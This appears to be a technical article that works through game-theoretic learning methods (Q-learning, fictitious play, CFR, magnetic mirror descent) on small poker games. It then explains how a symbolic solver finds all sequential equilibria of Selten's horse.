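Q-learning estimates the average payoff of each move at each information set. After every game, it shifts the estimates for the moves it made a little towards the payoff it received. A greedy Q-learner makes the move with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves during training. Its final strategy is therefore deterministic: Alice either always bluffs or never does, and Bob either always calls or never does. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that some value-based methods can't express a randomised strategy. In one-card poker, a deterministic strategy has an exploitability of at least 1/3 for Alice and at least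 1/6 for Bob.

More accurate estimates don't solve this problem. Both players are indifferent at the equilibrium, so even a learner with perfect estimates has two equal numbers and can't derive 1/3 or 2/3 from them.

Two greedy learners don't settle on a pair of deterministic strategies either. If Alice always bluffs, Bob learns to call. Alice then loses 2 on every bluff, so she stops. Bob now faces bets only from Kings, so he learns to fold, and bluffing becomes profitable again. Single-agent methods treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this assumption is correct while the opponent's strategy is frozen but wrong when both strategies change during training.

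### Circling the equilibrium

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities directly, so they can represent any mixture. They compute how the payoff changes with each probability and take a small step in the direction that improves it. The formula for U gives a rate of change of (2 − 3c)/2 for Alice's b and (3b − 1)/2 for Bob's c. Alice keeps bluffing more often as long as Bob calls less than two-thirds of the time, and Bob keeps calling more often as long as Alice bluffs more than a third of the time.

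Both rates are zero at the equilibrium, but learners that start anywhere else never reach it. If you plot b against c, they always move at right angles to the line from their current point to the equilibrium at (1/3, 2/3). With infinitely small steps they move around a circle forever, but with steps of size 0.1 they spiral outwards, because each step increases their distance from the equilibrium by about 1.1 per cent. Learners that start at b = c = 1/2 complete one lap and reach c = 1 during the second.

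Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, behaves similarly. The share of each move grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The OpenSpiel tutorial for Gambit runs it on rock-paper-scissors, starting from 30 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 40 per cent scissors. Against this mixture, rock earns 0.1, paper −0.1 and scissors 0, so rock's share initially grows at a rate of 0.03 and paper's shrinks at the same rate. Once rock is common, paper starts to do well, and later scissors does. Over 100 steps of size 0.1, a little less than one full cycle, the shares oscillate around 1/3 without settling, but their running averages move towards 1/3.

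The payoffs of the three moves always sum to zero, so in continuous time the product of the three shares never changes. It is 0.036 at the tutorial's starting point and 1/27, or about 0.037, at the equilibrium, so the path can't reach the equilibrium. Each finite step lowers the product slightly and pushes the path outwards.

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. Under these rules, strategies in a two-player zero-sum game keep returning close to where they started if every move has positive probability in equilibrium, even with hidden information. One-card poker meets this condition only after you fix Alice's bet with a King, because players never fold a King in equilibrium.

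### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949. In each round, both players make a best response to the average of their opponent's play so far. In one-card poker, Alice bluffs if Bob has called in fewer than two-thirds of the rounds, and Bob calls if Alice has bluffed in more than a third. We assume that an indifferent player repeats their last choice and that play starts with a bluff and a call.

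Alice then bluffs once, refrains for six rounds, and bluffs for the next twelve. Bob calls for four rounds, folds for six, and starts calling again in round 11. Each choice is deterministic, and the runs keep getting longer. The average frequencies nevertheless move towards 1/3 and 2/3, because each player switches soon after the opponent's average crosses the critical value. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits Julia Robinson with the 1951 proof that fictitious play converges in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

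The speed of convergence remained uncertain for much longer. Robinson's argument gives a bound of t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a game with m rows and n columns, which is extremely slow for large games. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of t^(−1/2), at which reducing the error tenfold would take a hundred times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in 2014 for games where an adversary breaks the ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a 10-by-10 game that has no ties after the first step and whose error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), so the same improvement takes at least a thousand times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent can be as close to zero as you like, even without ties.

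### Regret matching and CFR

A player's regret for a move is how much more the player would have earned by always making that move against the same play by the opponent. Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, keeps a running total of regret for each move. It ignores the negative totals and plays each remaining move with probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, it plays all moves with equal probability.

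Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, applies regret matching separately at every information set. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that this also keeps regret low in the game as a whole. Each iteration has four steps:

1. For each move a at information set I, calculate the counterfactual value v(I, a). This is the player's expected payoff from a at each position in I, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play to that position, and added up over the positions. The player's own earlier probabilities don't count.
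2. Subtract the average value of the current strategy: r(I, a) = v(I, a) − Σ σ(I, a′) · v(I, a′), where σ(I, a′) is the current probability of a′.
3. Add r(I, a) to the running total R(I, a).
4. Set the next strategy by regret matching: the probability of a is the positive part of R(I, a) divided by the sum of the positive parts at I.

CFR starts from uniform play in one-card poker and updates both players at the same time. With a Queen, Alice expects −1/2 from betting, because Bob calls half the time, and −1 from folding. Her current mixture averages −3/4, so betting is 1/4 better and folding 1/4 worse. She gets a Queen half the time, so the regrets are +1/8 and −1/8. With a King, the regrets are +5/8 for betting and −5/8 for folding. Bob faces a bet from a King with probability 1/4 and from a Queen with probability 1/4. Weighted by these probabilities, calling is worth 0 and folding −1/2,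 so his regrets are +1/4 for calling and −1/4 for folding. At every information set only one action has positive regret, so in the second iteration Alice always bets and Bob always calls.

In the second iteration, betting a Queen yields −2 and folding would yield −1. The regret for folding is 1/2 · 1 = 1/2, and the regret for betting is 0 because Alice always bets. The totals are now 1/8 for betting and −1/8 + 1/2 = 3/8 for folding, so Alice's next probability of bluffing with a Queen is (1/8) / (1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4, after 1/2 in the first iteration and 1 in the second. Bob breaks even by calling and would lose 1 by folding, so he keeps calling.

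Continuing the arithmetic gives the following figures. The last two columns add the two players' exploitabilities together.

| Iteration | Alice bets a Queen | Bob calls | Average bet with a Queen | Average call | Exploitability of latest pair | Exploitability of average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
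| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

Bob is slow to start folding because the second iteration gave folding a large negative total, which has to rise above zero before he folds. CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, resets every negative total to zero after each iteration. With this change alone, Alice's third bluffing probability is 1/5 instead of 1/4, and Bob begins to fold in the fourth iteration instead of the seventh.

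### Why the average converges

Let U(x, y) be Alice's payoff when she uses realization plan x and Bob uses y, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the plans over T iterations. Regret is the difference between the best fixed plan and actual play, so

- Alice's best payoff against ȳ, times T, equals her actual total payoff plus her regret;
- the lowest payoff to which Bob can hold x̄, times T, equals that same total minus Bob's regret.

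Subtract one line from the other and the actual payoffs cancel. What remains is the sum of the two exploitabilities:

exploitability of (x̄, ȳ) = (Alice's regret + Bob's regret) / T.

After two iterations of the poker example, Alice's positive regret totals are 5/8 for betting a King and 3/8 for folding a Queen, and Bob's is 1/4 for calling. They sum to 5/4, and dividing by the 2 iterations gives 0.625, shown in the table as 0.63. If regret grows more slowly than the number of iterations T, the exploitability of the average strategy goes to zero, however much the individual strategies swing.

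The argument works because U is linear in the realization plans, so it applies to the average of those plans and not to the average of the behaviour strategies. At a later information set, averaging the plans means weighting each iteration's move probabilities by the probability, under that iteration's strategy, that the player makes the earlier moves that lead there. In one-card poker the two averages are the same because each player moves at most once.

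Regret matching keeps each total regret after T iterations below a constant times √T, so the exploitability of the average strategy shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Zinkevich and colleagues proved a bound for each player of the payoff range times the number of the player's information sets times the square root of the number of moves, all divided by √T. For one-card poker, this comes to about 17/√T for both players together. After ten iterations the bound is 5.4, while the actual figure is 0.23. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) also notes that these methods usually do much better than their worst case, and that weighting later iterations more heavily is common.

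Optimistic methods predict the next payoffs, for example by assuming they will equal the last ones, and use the prediction to choose the next strategy. Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, summarise earlier proofs that these methods improve the rate to 1/T. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) gives a version of CFR whose total regret stays below a constant however long it runs, which also implies a rate of 1/T.

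### The latest strategy

Using the average strategy is inconvenient because the computer has to store a second copy of the strategy, and a neural network can't easily average its own past versions. Lee and colleagues proved that the latest strategy of CFR need not converge, with either regret matching or the CFR+ version. It diverges on rock-paper-scissors. The latest strategy of optimistic mirror descent, a method that minimises regret over whole realization plans, does converge. With one choice of regulariser, and if the equilibrium is unique, it converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The latest strategy can also do well without a proof of convergence. In heads-up limit hold'em, Michael Bowling's group found that the last strategy of CFR+ was better than the average.

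The latest strategy in regret matching can also converge if the algorithm normalises its regret totals. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, studied IREG-PRM+, which evaluates payoffs twice per round and uses the size of the regret totals to set its own step size. The steps shrink as the totals grow, and they proved that the size of the totals always reaches a finite limit. The latest strategies then converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game in table form. Near a unique equilibrium, the rate is linear if the final step size is small enough, a condition that held in all 184 random games where they could measure the limit. The proof doesn't cover game trees. For CFR on trees, the scale-invariant paper guarantees only that some iteration among the first T has an error of order 1/√T, without identifying which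 one.

These proofs assume that each learner sees the opponent's exact probabilities, or at least the expected payoff of every move against them, but players at a table see only the moves. In *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020) proved that if both learners see only moves and keep their regret as low as possible, their strategies can't converge to the equilibrium in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium mixes every move. One-card poker becomes such a game when Alice always bets a King. Suppose Bob is already calling two-thirds of the time. By luck he will sometimes call more or less often, and a learner that responds strongly enough to keep regret low will follow these fluctuations. The theorem assumes that a learner's response is monotonic in the average of the opponent's past moves. It also covers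 variants that put extra weight on recent moves, so optimism doesn't help.

### Regularised learning

Another way to stop the cycling is to change the game slightly by adding an entropy bonus, scaled by a temperature α, that rewards each player for randomising. The payoffs still move the players' strategies around in a circle, but the bonus also moves them inwards, so they follow a spiral. The spiral ends at a quantal response equilibrium, in which better moves are more likely but no move has probability zero.

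Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into magnetic mirror descent. Each update chooses, at every information set, the strategy π that maximises

(expected payoff of π) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ),

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, πₜ is the current strategy, η is a step size, and ρ is a fixed strategy called the magnet. The solution is explicit: the new probability of a move is proportional to

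[πₜ · ρ^(αη) · e^(ηq)]^(1/(1+αη)),

where q is the average payoff of the move. With a uniform magnet, α = 0.2 and η = 0.02, the first update from uniform play changes Alice's bluffing probability from 0.5 to about 0.5025, where CFR jumped to 1.

To find where the updates stop in one-card poker, set the new probability equal to the old one. With a uniform magnet this gives

ln(b / (1 − b)) = (2 − 3c) / α and ln(c / (1 − c)) = (3b − 1) / ((1 + b)α),

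if Alice always bets a King, which at these temperatures she almost always does. The numerators and the factor 1 + b come from the payoff differences between the two moves at each information set. Each information set randomises independently, so the solution is an agent quantal response equilibrium.

| Temperature α | Alice bets a Queen | Bob calls | Sum of exploitabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
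| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

A learner that has converged perfectly at α = 0.2 therefore bluffs about a quarter more often than it should. The bonus pulls Alice towards bluffing half the time, and she stays below that rate only if bluffing earns her less than not bluffing. Bob therefore has to call more than two-thirds of the time, which he does only if Alice bluffs more than a third of the time. The size of the bias also depends on how the bonus is applied. If Alice and Bob receive it for randomising over whole plans at the same temperature, the bluffing rate is about 0.44, because a bluff affects only the half of the games in which Alice has a Queen, while the bonus applies to all of them.

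Sokota and colleagues prove linear convergence for the version that uses realization plans, with a step size of up to α divided by the square of a constant that measures the size of the payoffs. If that constant is 1, the largest entry in the payoff matrix of the one-card game, the guaranteed error falls by a factor of 1 + α² per iteration. The error halves in about 18 iterations at α = 0.2 and in about 280 at α = 0.05, so a smaller α reduces the bias but slows the guaranteed convergence. The version that works separately at each information set has no convergence proof, although it converged to the agent quantal response equilibrium in all four games they tried.

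You can reach a Nash equilibrium by lowering the temperature over time or by moving the magnet. To move it, you solve the regularised game, make the solution the new magnet, and solve again. With the temperature α held at 0.2 in one-card poker, the successive solutions for (b, c) are (0.41, 0.69), (0.332, 0.689), (0.325, 0.669) and (0.332, 0.665). The bias still disappears because the magnet ends up at the equilibrium.

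Perolat and colleagues used the same principle two years earlier in the method that DeepMind later developed as R-NaD (regularised Nash dynamics). They subtract η · log(π/μ) from a player's payoff for each move, where η is the strength of the regularisation and μ is a reference strategy. In one zero-sum version, they also add the same amount to the opponent's payoff. The learning dynamics then converge to the equilibrium of the altered game, which becomes the next μ. They proved that this sequence reaches a Nash equilibrium of the original game if every equilibrium of that game gives every move positive probability, and conjectured that it also does so in other cases.

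### Kuhn and Leduc poker

OpenSpiel's reinforcement-learning agents can't train on games imported from a Gambit file, and researchers normally report results for two slightly larger poker games, Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. In Kuhn poker, each player antes one chip and gets one of three cards, and there is a single round of betting with one-chip bets. The game has 12 information sets, and the player who moves first loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in equilibrium. The second player's equilibrium strategy is unique, but the first player may bluff with the lowest card at any rate from 0 to 1/3 if it sets its other probabilities to match, so two learners can both be perfect and still play differently. Leduc poker has six cards, a public card, a second betting round and 936 information sets.

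Regularised methods were already close to equilibrium in the older experiments. Perolat and colleagues trained a neural network on Leduc and reached a summed exploitability of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play, which combines fictitious play with deep learning. A tabular method from the same line of work took 200,000 iterations to reach about 0.08, while magnetic mirror descent took fewer than 1,000. Sokota and colleagues found that magnetic mirror descent matched or beat CFR when they lowered the temperature or moved the magnet, but CFR+ was still the strongest overall.

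In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), CFR+ brings exploitability on Kuhn poker below 0.01 within 340 iterations, and plain CFR does so within 930. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) reports the average of the two players' exploitabilities in the same game. This average starts at 11/24, or about 0.46, for uniform play. For CFR's average strategy, it is 0.0162 after 256 updates and 0.0036 after 4,096. Sixteen times as many updates reduce the error by a factor of 4.5, close to the factor of 4 that the 1/√T bound predicts.

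Learners with less information do much worse. The same study ran exponential weights, a rule that multiplies the weight of better plans, over each player's 64 pure plans in Kuhn poker. When the learners sampled plans and saw little else, the gap of the average strategy was 0.227 after 4,096 rounds and 0.156 after 16,384. When each learner also saw what every other plan would have earned against the opponent's sampled plan, the gap was 0.208 and 0.112 after the same numbers of rounds. These rounds aren't comparable with CFR updates, since a CFR update goes through the whole tree. Replacing CFR's tables with neural networks also gives worse results on games this small. In *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025), the final exploitability was 0.06 to 0.18 on Kuhn and 0.24 to 0.45 on Leduc, depending on the configuration.

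Fictitious play got stuck at 0.33 in the economics survey's Kuhn poker experiment. Robinson's theorem rules out a permanent plateau for fictitious play over whole strategies, so the plateau comes from the implementation. The survey links the difference between fictitious play and CFR to CFR's weighting by reach probabilities. It is easy to leave out these weights when averaging in a game where a player can move twice.

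The worked example above updates Alice and Bob simultaneously. If the updates alternate instead, so that Bob responds to the strategy Alice has just computed, the computation is routinely 10 to 100 times faster. In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, Li and Huang (2026) tested the common explanation that Bob benefits from a preview of Alice's strategy, much like the predictions in optimistic methods. They gave an optimistic learner the same preview on a family of two-by-two games, and its error was still 5 to 154 times larger than with alternation. Alternation stores the new information permanently in the regret totals, while an optimistic method uses its prediction once and discards it. Li and Huang don't yet have a full explanation for the speedup.

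Language models now write such algorithms too. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) started from CFR+ and evolved a variant called VAD-CFR. After 1,000 iterations, VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability of the methods tested on 15 of 18 games and was among the top three on the others. On three-player Leduc, where no theorem guarantees such a result, its exploitability fell below 0.001, while most of the other methods levelled off higher.

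### More players and general-sum payoffs

The proof for the average strategy depends on the actual payoffs cancelling, which happens only if one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose instead that two players each choose Left or Right. Both get 2 if they both choose Left, both get 1 if they both choose Right, and otherwise they get nothing. If they choose Left together in odd rounds and Right together in even rounds, each averages 1.5 a round. Always choosing Left would have earned 1 and always choosing Right 0.5, so neither has any regret. But each player's average strategy is to choose Left half the time. Two players who do this independently earn 0.75 each on average, and either could earn 1 by always choosing Left, so the average strategies aren't an equilibrium.

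In general, no-regret play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combined choices, such as Left-Left half the time and Right-Right the other half, from which no player gains by committing to a fixed strategy in advance. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often credit no-regret self-play with reaching correlated equilibria, which are stricter because no player gains by deviating even after learning their own assigned choice. Minimizing ordinary regret doesn't guarantee this. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, note that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, which makes a fast general method unlikely. Impossibility theorems also rule out learning rules that always lead to a Nash equilibrium when each player adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs.

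The other methods also lose their guarantees. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a three-by-three general-sum game in which the averages of fictitious play cycle forever, although fictitious play converges in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from deviating. Perolat and colleagues' convergence proof for regularised learning covers two-player zero-sum games and some larger games that break down into zero-sum contests between pairs of players, but not three-player poker. With three players, the zero-sum argument fails even if all payoffs still add up to zero, because one player's loss no longer has to be a gain for any particular opponent.

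## Selten's horse: finding every sequential equilibrium

In one-card poker, play reaches every information set, so the Nash equilibrium is also sequential. In 1975 Reinhard Selten published a three-player game in which some Nash equilibria depend on a player planning a bad move at a position that play never reaches, and subgame perfection does not exclude them. Game theorists call it Selten's horse because its tree looks like a horse when drawn. The game is small enough for a computer to find every sequential equilibrium, and learners can get stuck at the non-sequential equilibria.

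### The game and its Nash equilibria

Player 1 chooses D (down) or C (continue). After C, player 2 chooses d or c, with the same meanings. If both continue, the game ends and everyone gets 1. If either goes down, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which of them did. Player 3 therefore has one information set with two positions. Graf and colleagues use the payoffs from Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's textbook *A Course in Game Theory* (1994):

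| Play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, then L | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D, then R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C and d, then L | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C and d, then R | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C and c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Players 1 and 2 always want player 3 to choose L. Player 3 prefers L after D and R after d. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of D, d and L, and let m be player 3's belief that play came through D. The moves then have these expected payoffs for the player who makes them:

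| Player | Going down, or L | Continuing, or R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D: 3z | C: 1 − y + 4yz |
| 2 | d: 4z | c: 1 |
| 3 | L: 2m | R: 1 − m |

Suppose player 1 always plays D. Player 3 then knows play came through D and chooses L, so z = 1. D gives player 1 a payoff of 3, and C would give 1 + 3y, so player 1 has no reason to change if y is at most 2/3. Player 2 never moves, so any plan is a best response. D and L therefore form a Nash equilibrium with any y up to 2/3.

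Now suppose player 1 always plays C. If player 2 ever played d, player 3 would know that d had been played and would choose R, so player 2 would get 0 instead of 1. Player 2 therefore always plays c. Player 3 never moves, but z can be at most 1/4, because otherwise d would give player 2 more than 1. D would then give player 1 3z, which is at most 3/4, so player 1 prefers C. This gives another family of equilibria, with C, c, and any z up to 1/4.

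There are no other Nash equilibria, because player 1 can't mix in equilibrium. Mixing requires 3z = 1 − y + 4yz, and because play then sometimes reaches player 2, player 2 must also be playing a best response. If player 2 always plays c, the equation gives z = 1/3, but then d would be better. If player 2 always plays d, it gives z = 0, but then c would be better. If player 2 mixes, z must be 1/4, and the equation fails because its left side is 3/4 and its right side is 1.

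### Why only one family is sequential

In the equilibria with D and L, player 2 plans to play c with probability at least 1/3. Player 2's information set has only one position, so player 2's belief there is certain. Because player 3 plays L, d would give player 2 a payoff of 4 and c only 1. Sequential rationality therefore requires player 2 to play d with certainty. Player 1 would then switch to C to get 4 instead of 3, so none of these equilibria is sequential.

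Subgame perfection does not detect the problem, because a subgame starting at player 2's position would split player 3's information set.

The equilibria with C and c are sequential if player 3 has suitable beliefs. L is worth 2m and R is worth 1 − m, so R is at least as good when m ≤ 1/3. If player 3 always plays R, any m from 0 to 1/3 will do. If player 3 plays L with a positive probability up to 1/4, the two moves must be equally good, so m is exactly 1/3. These beliefs are consistent. When player 1 slips to D with probability p and player 2 slips to d with probability q, Bayes' rule gives

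m = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Player 3's belief that player 1 slipped can approach any value from 0 to 1 as the slip probabilities go to zero, depending on their ratio. It approaches 1/3 if player 2 slips twice as often as player 1.

The equilibria that sequential rationality excludes give the three players payoffs of 3, 3 and 2, while the sequential equilibria give each player 1. Sequential equilibrium is a condition on how players choose, and it can rule out an outcome that everyone prefers.

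### The system of equations

This game is small enough to solve by hand, as above, but it is easy to miss solutions that way. Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024), in *A Symbolic Sequential Equilibria Solver for Game Theory Explorer*, point out that Osborne and Rubinstein discuss only the sequential equilibria in which player 3's belief is 1/3. Their program is the first to find all sequential equilibria of a general finite game. It writes both conditions as a single system of polynomial equations and inequalities whose solutions are exactly the sequential equilibria.

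The program checks sequential rationality with the one-shot deviation principle, which Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth proved for sequential equilibrium in 1996. If beliefs are consistent, it is enough to check that no player gains by changing their choice at one information set while keeping the rest of their strategy fixed. Without consistent beliefs, a strategy can pass this check and still not be sequentially rational. Graf and colleagues give an example in which a player moves twice and holds conflicting beliefs at the two information sets. Changing the later choice lowers the player's expected payoff from 2 to 0 under the later beliefs but raises it from 1 to 2 under the earlier ones. The strategy passes the check because no single change is profitable under the beliefs at the information set where it is made, even though the player would prefer, at the earlier set, to change the later choice.

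Local optimality translates into two conditions for each move a at information set I. Write V(a) for the expected payoff of a given the player's beliefs, and U for the expected payoff of the player's current mixture. Then

V(a) − U ≤ 0 and β(a) · (V(a) − U) = 0.

No move may have a higher expected payoff than the current mixture, and every move played with positive probability must have the same expected payoff as the mixture. These conditions are like those in the linear complementarity problem for general-sum games, except that the beliefs are also variables.

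The horse has ten variables: six move probabilities and four beliefs. Two of the beliefs are always 1, because players 1 and 2 know their positions, and the remaining probabilities come in pairs that sum to 1. That leaves x, y, z and m, each between 0 and 1. The difference in payoff between going down and continuing is g₁ = 3z − (1 − y + 4yz) for player 1 and g₂ = 4z − 1 for player 2. For player 3, the difference between L and R is g₃ = 3m − 1. The system is:

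- (1 − x)g₁ ≤ 0, xg₁ ≥ 0 and x(1 − x)g₁ = 0
- (1 − y)g₂ ≤ 0, yg₂ ≥ 0 and y(1 − y)g₂ = 0
- (1 − z)g₃ ≤ 0, zg₃ ≥ 0 and z(1 − z)g₃ = 0
- m(1 − x)y = (1 − m)x

The last line is the consistency condition. You can solve the system by considering the possible values of z:

1. If z is above 1/4, g₂ is positive, so y = 1. Then g₁ = −z, so x = 0, and the last line gives m = 0. That makes g₃ negative and z = 0, a contradiction.
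2. If z is below 1/4, g₂ is negative, so y = 0. Then g₁ = 3z − 1 is negative and x = 0. Both sides of the last line are 0, so it doesn't restrict m. The conditions for player 3 allow z = 0 with m ≤ 1/3, or a positive z with m = 1/3.
3. If z = 1/4, g₁ is −1/4, so x = 0. Player 3 is mixing, so m = 1/3, and the last line reduces to y/3 = 0.

The program returns the same solutions in two pieces: z = 0 with m between 0 and 1/3, and z between 0 and 1/4 with m = 1/3. The pieces meet at z = 0 and m = 1/3, so they form one connected component, although Graf and colleagues count two. If you plot z against m, the sequential equilibria form an L-shaped line.

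The program can also treat a payoff as an unknown and solve a family of games at once. For example, if we replace player 2's payoff of 4 after C, d and L with w, the equilibria with D and L are sequential exactly when w ≤ 1, because player 2 then has no reason to prefer d.

### Turning consistency into polynomials

In Selten's horse, if play reaches player 3 with positive probability, consistency requires m to be the conditional probability that play came through D. Otherwise, consistency doesn't restrict m. In larger games, the right equations are harder to find because beliefs at different off-path information sets can depend on each other.

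Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny showed in 1997 that a finite set of polynomial equations is always enough, and Graf and colleagues worked out the steps in enough detail to program them. If every move has positive probability, Bayes' rule makes the ratio of two beliefs at an information set equal to the ratio of the probabilities of reaching the two positions. Each of those is a product of move probabilities, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Write β̃ for the strategies with small mistakes. As the mistakes shrink, the expressions on the left have to approach the limits on the right:

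- log β̃(D) − log β̃(C) − log β̃(d) → log m − log(1 − m)
- log β̃(D) → log x
- log β̃(C) → log(1 − x)
- log β̃(d) → log y

The limits can be infinite, because the logarithm of 0 is −∞. An assessment is consistent if some sequence of finite numbers approaches all the limits. Kohlberg and Reny's theorem replaces the search for a sequence with a test. The assessment is consistent exactly when, for every combination of the lines in which the left-hand sides cancel, the same combination of the right-hand sides is either zero or undefined because it contains ∞ − ∞.

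In the horse, the left-hand sides cancel if you take the first line, subtract the second, and add the third and fourth. All other cancelling combinations are multiples of this one. The right-hand side becomes

log m − log(1 − m) − log x + log(1 − x) + log y = 0,

and undoing the logarithms gives m(1 − x)y = (1 − m)x. If x and y are both 0, the sum contains ∞ − ∞ and passes, while the polynomial equation becomes 0 = 0.

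In general there are infinitely many combinations, and checking a basis for them isn't enough. Suppose player 1 should choose Out but may slip to a or b. Player 2 then moves without knowing which slip occurred, and after one of player 2's moves, player 3 moves without knowing either. As Graf and colleagues explain, consistency requires the two players to hold the same beliefs about the slip, even though both information sets are off-path. Write s₂ and s₃ for the beliefs of players 2 and 3 that the slip was a. Comparing each belief with player 1's strategy gives

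s₂β(b) = (1 − s₂)β(a) and s₃β(b) = (1 − s₃)β(a).

Both equations become 0 = 0 if player 1 always chooses Out. Subtracting one combination from the other before exponentiating gives s₂(1 − s₃) = (1 − s₂)s₃, so the beliefs must be equal. The program must find this equation as well.

It does so by looking at the pattern of infinite limits. For a given pattern, a combination avoids ∞ − ∞ only if its coefficients have certain signs. The combinations with those signs form a cone, meaning that sums and positive multiples of its members also belong to it. This cone has finitely many flat sides, so every member is a sum of positive multiples of vectors from a finite set, called extreme directions. If the extreme directions pass the test, so does everything else in the cone. The extreme directions can be chosen to have whole-number entries, so each one gives a polynomial equation.

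The zero probabilities aren't known in advance, so the program has to consider every pattern. Each limit can be −∞, finite or +∞, which gives 3^M cones, where M is the number of moves plus the number of pairs of positions that share an information set. The horse has six moves and one such pair, so M = 7 and there are 2,187 cones. Moves that lie on the path to both positions of every pair, or to neither, don't affect consistency. Removing c, L and R leaves M = 4 and 81 cones, which together yield only the one equation. A standard algorithm for finding extreme directions adds one restriction at a time, so running it separately for each cone would repeat many steps. Graf and colleagues save the intermediate results and process each cone once.

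### Solving the system and what it costs

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition then solves the polynomials exactly. It divides the solutions into cells and describes each cell by a list of intervals, one for each variable, whose endpoints depend only on the variables earlier in the list. To find a particular equilibrium, you choose a value for the first variable from its interval, use it to calculate the next interval, and continue down the list. This can describe infinitely many equilibria in a few lines. The payoffs must be rational numbers.

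Finding the horse's sequential and Nash equilibria took about three seconds on an Intel i7 processor. Larger games can take far longer, because the time for cylindrical algebraic decomposition can be double exponential in the number of variables. The number of cones grows only exponentially, but this is already prohibitive for moderately large games. Kuhn poker has 24 moves and 12 information sets with two positions each, so M is at least 36, which means more than 10¹⁷ cones before any pruning. It also has 24 free variables, compared with four in the horse. Graf and colleagues mention Kuhn poker as a target for future versions of their program, although a tiny linear program is enough to find one of its Nash equilibria.

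Users can reduce the computation by searching only for pure-strategy equilibria or by adding the equations for Nash equilibrium. The extra equations don't change the solutions, since every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but they sometimes make the system faster to solve. Neither method makes it feasible to solve large games.

### Following a path to one equilibrium

If you need only one sequential equilibrium, you can follow a path of strategies that give every move positive probability. Bayes' rule then determines all beliefs along the path, so the limit is consistent. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey provided such a path in 1998 with the logit version of agent quantal response equilibrium, which also describes the bias of regularised learners. This version applies the exp(λ · payoff) rule to the moves at each information set instead of to whole strategies. Its path approaches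 a sequential equilibrium as λ grows. Theodore Turocy turned this into a numerical method in 2010.

For the horse, solving the logit equations numerically gives the following points:

| λ | D | d | L | Belief that play came through D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.106 | 0.262 |
| 100 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0077 | 0.317 |
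| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0.0007 | 0.331 |

The path ends at C, c and R with a belief of 1/3, the point where the two pieces of the symbolic solution meet. This is because the probability of D is roughly exp(−λ(1 − 3z)) and the probability of d is roughly exp(−λ(1 − 4z)), so their ratio is roughly exp(−λz). Player 3's belief can approach 1/3 only if this ratio approaches 1/2, which requires z to be close to (ln 2)/λ.

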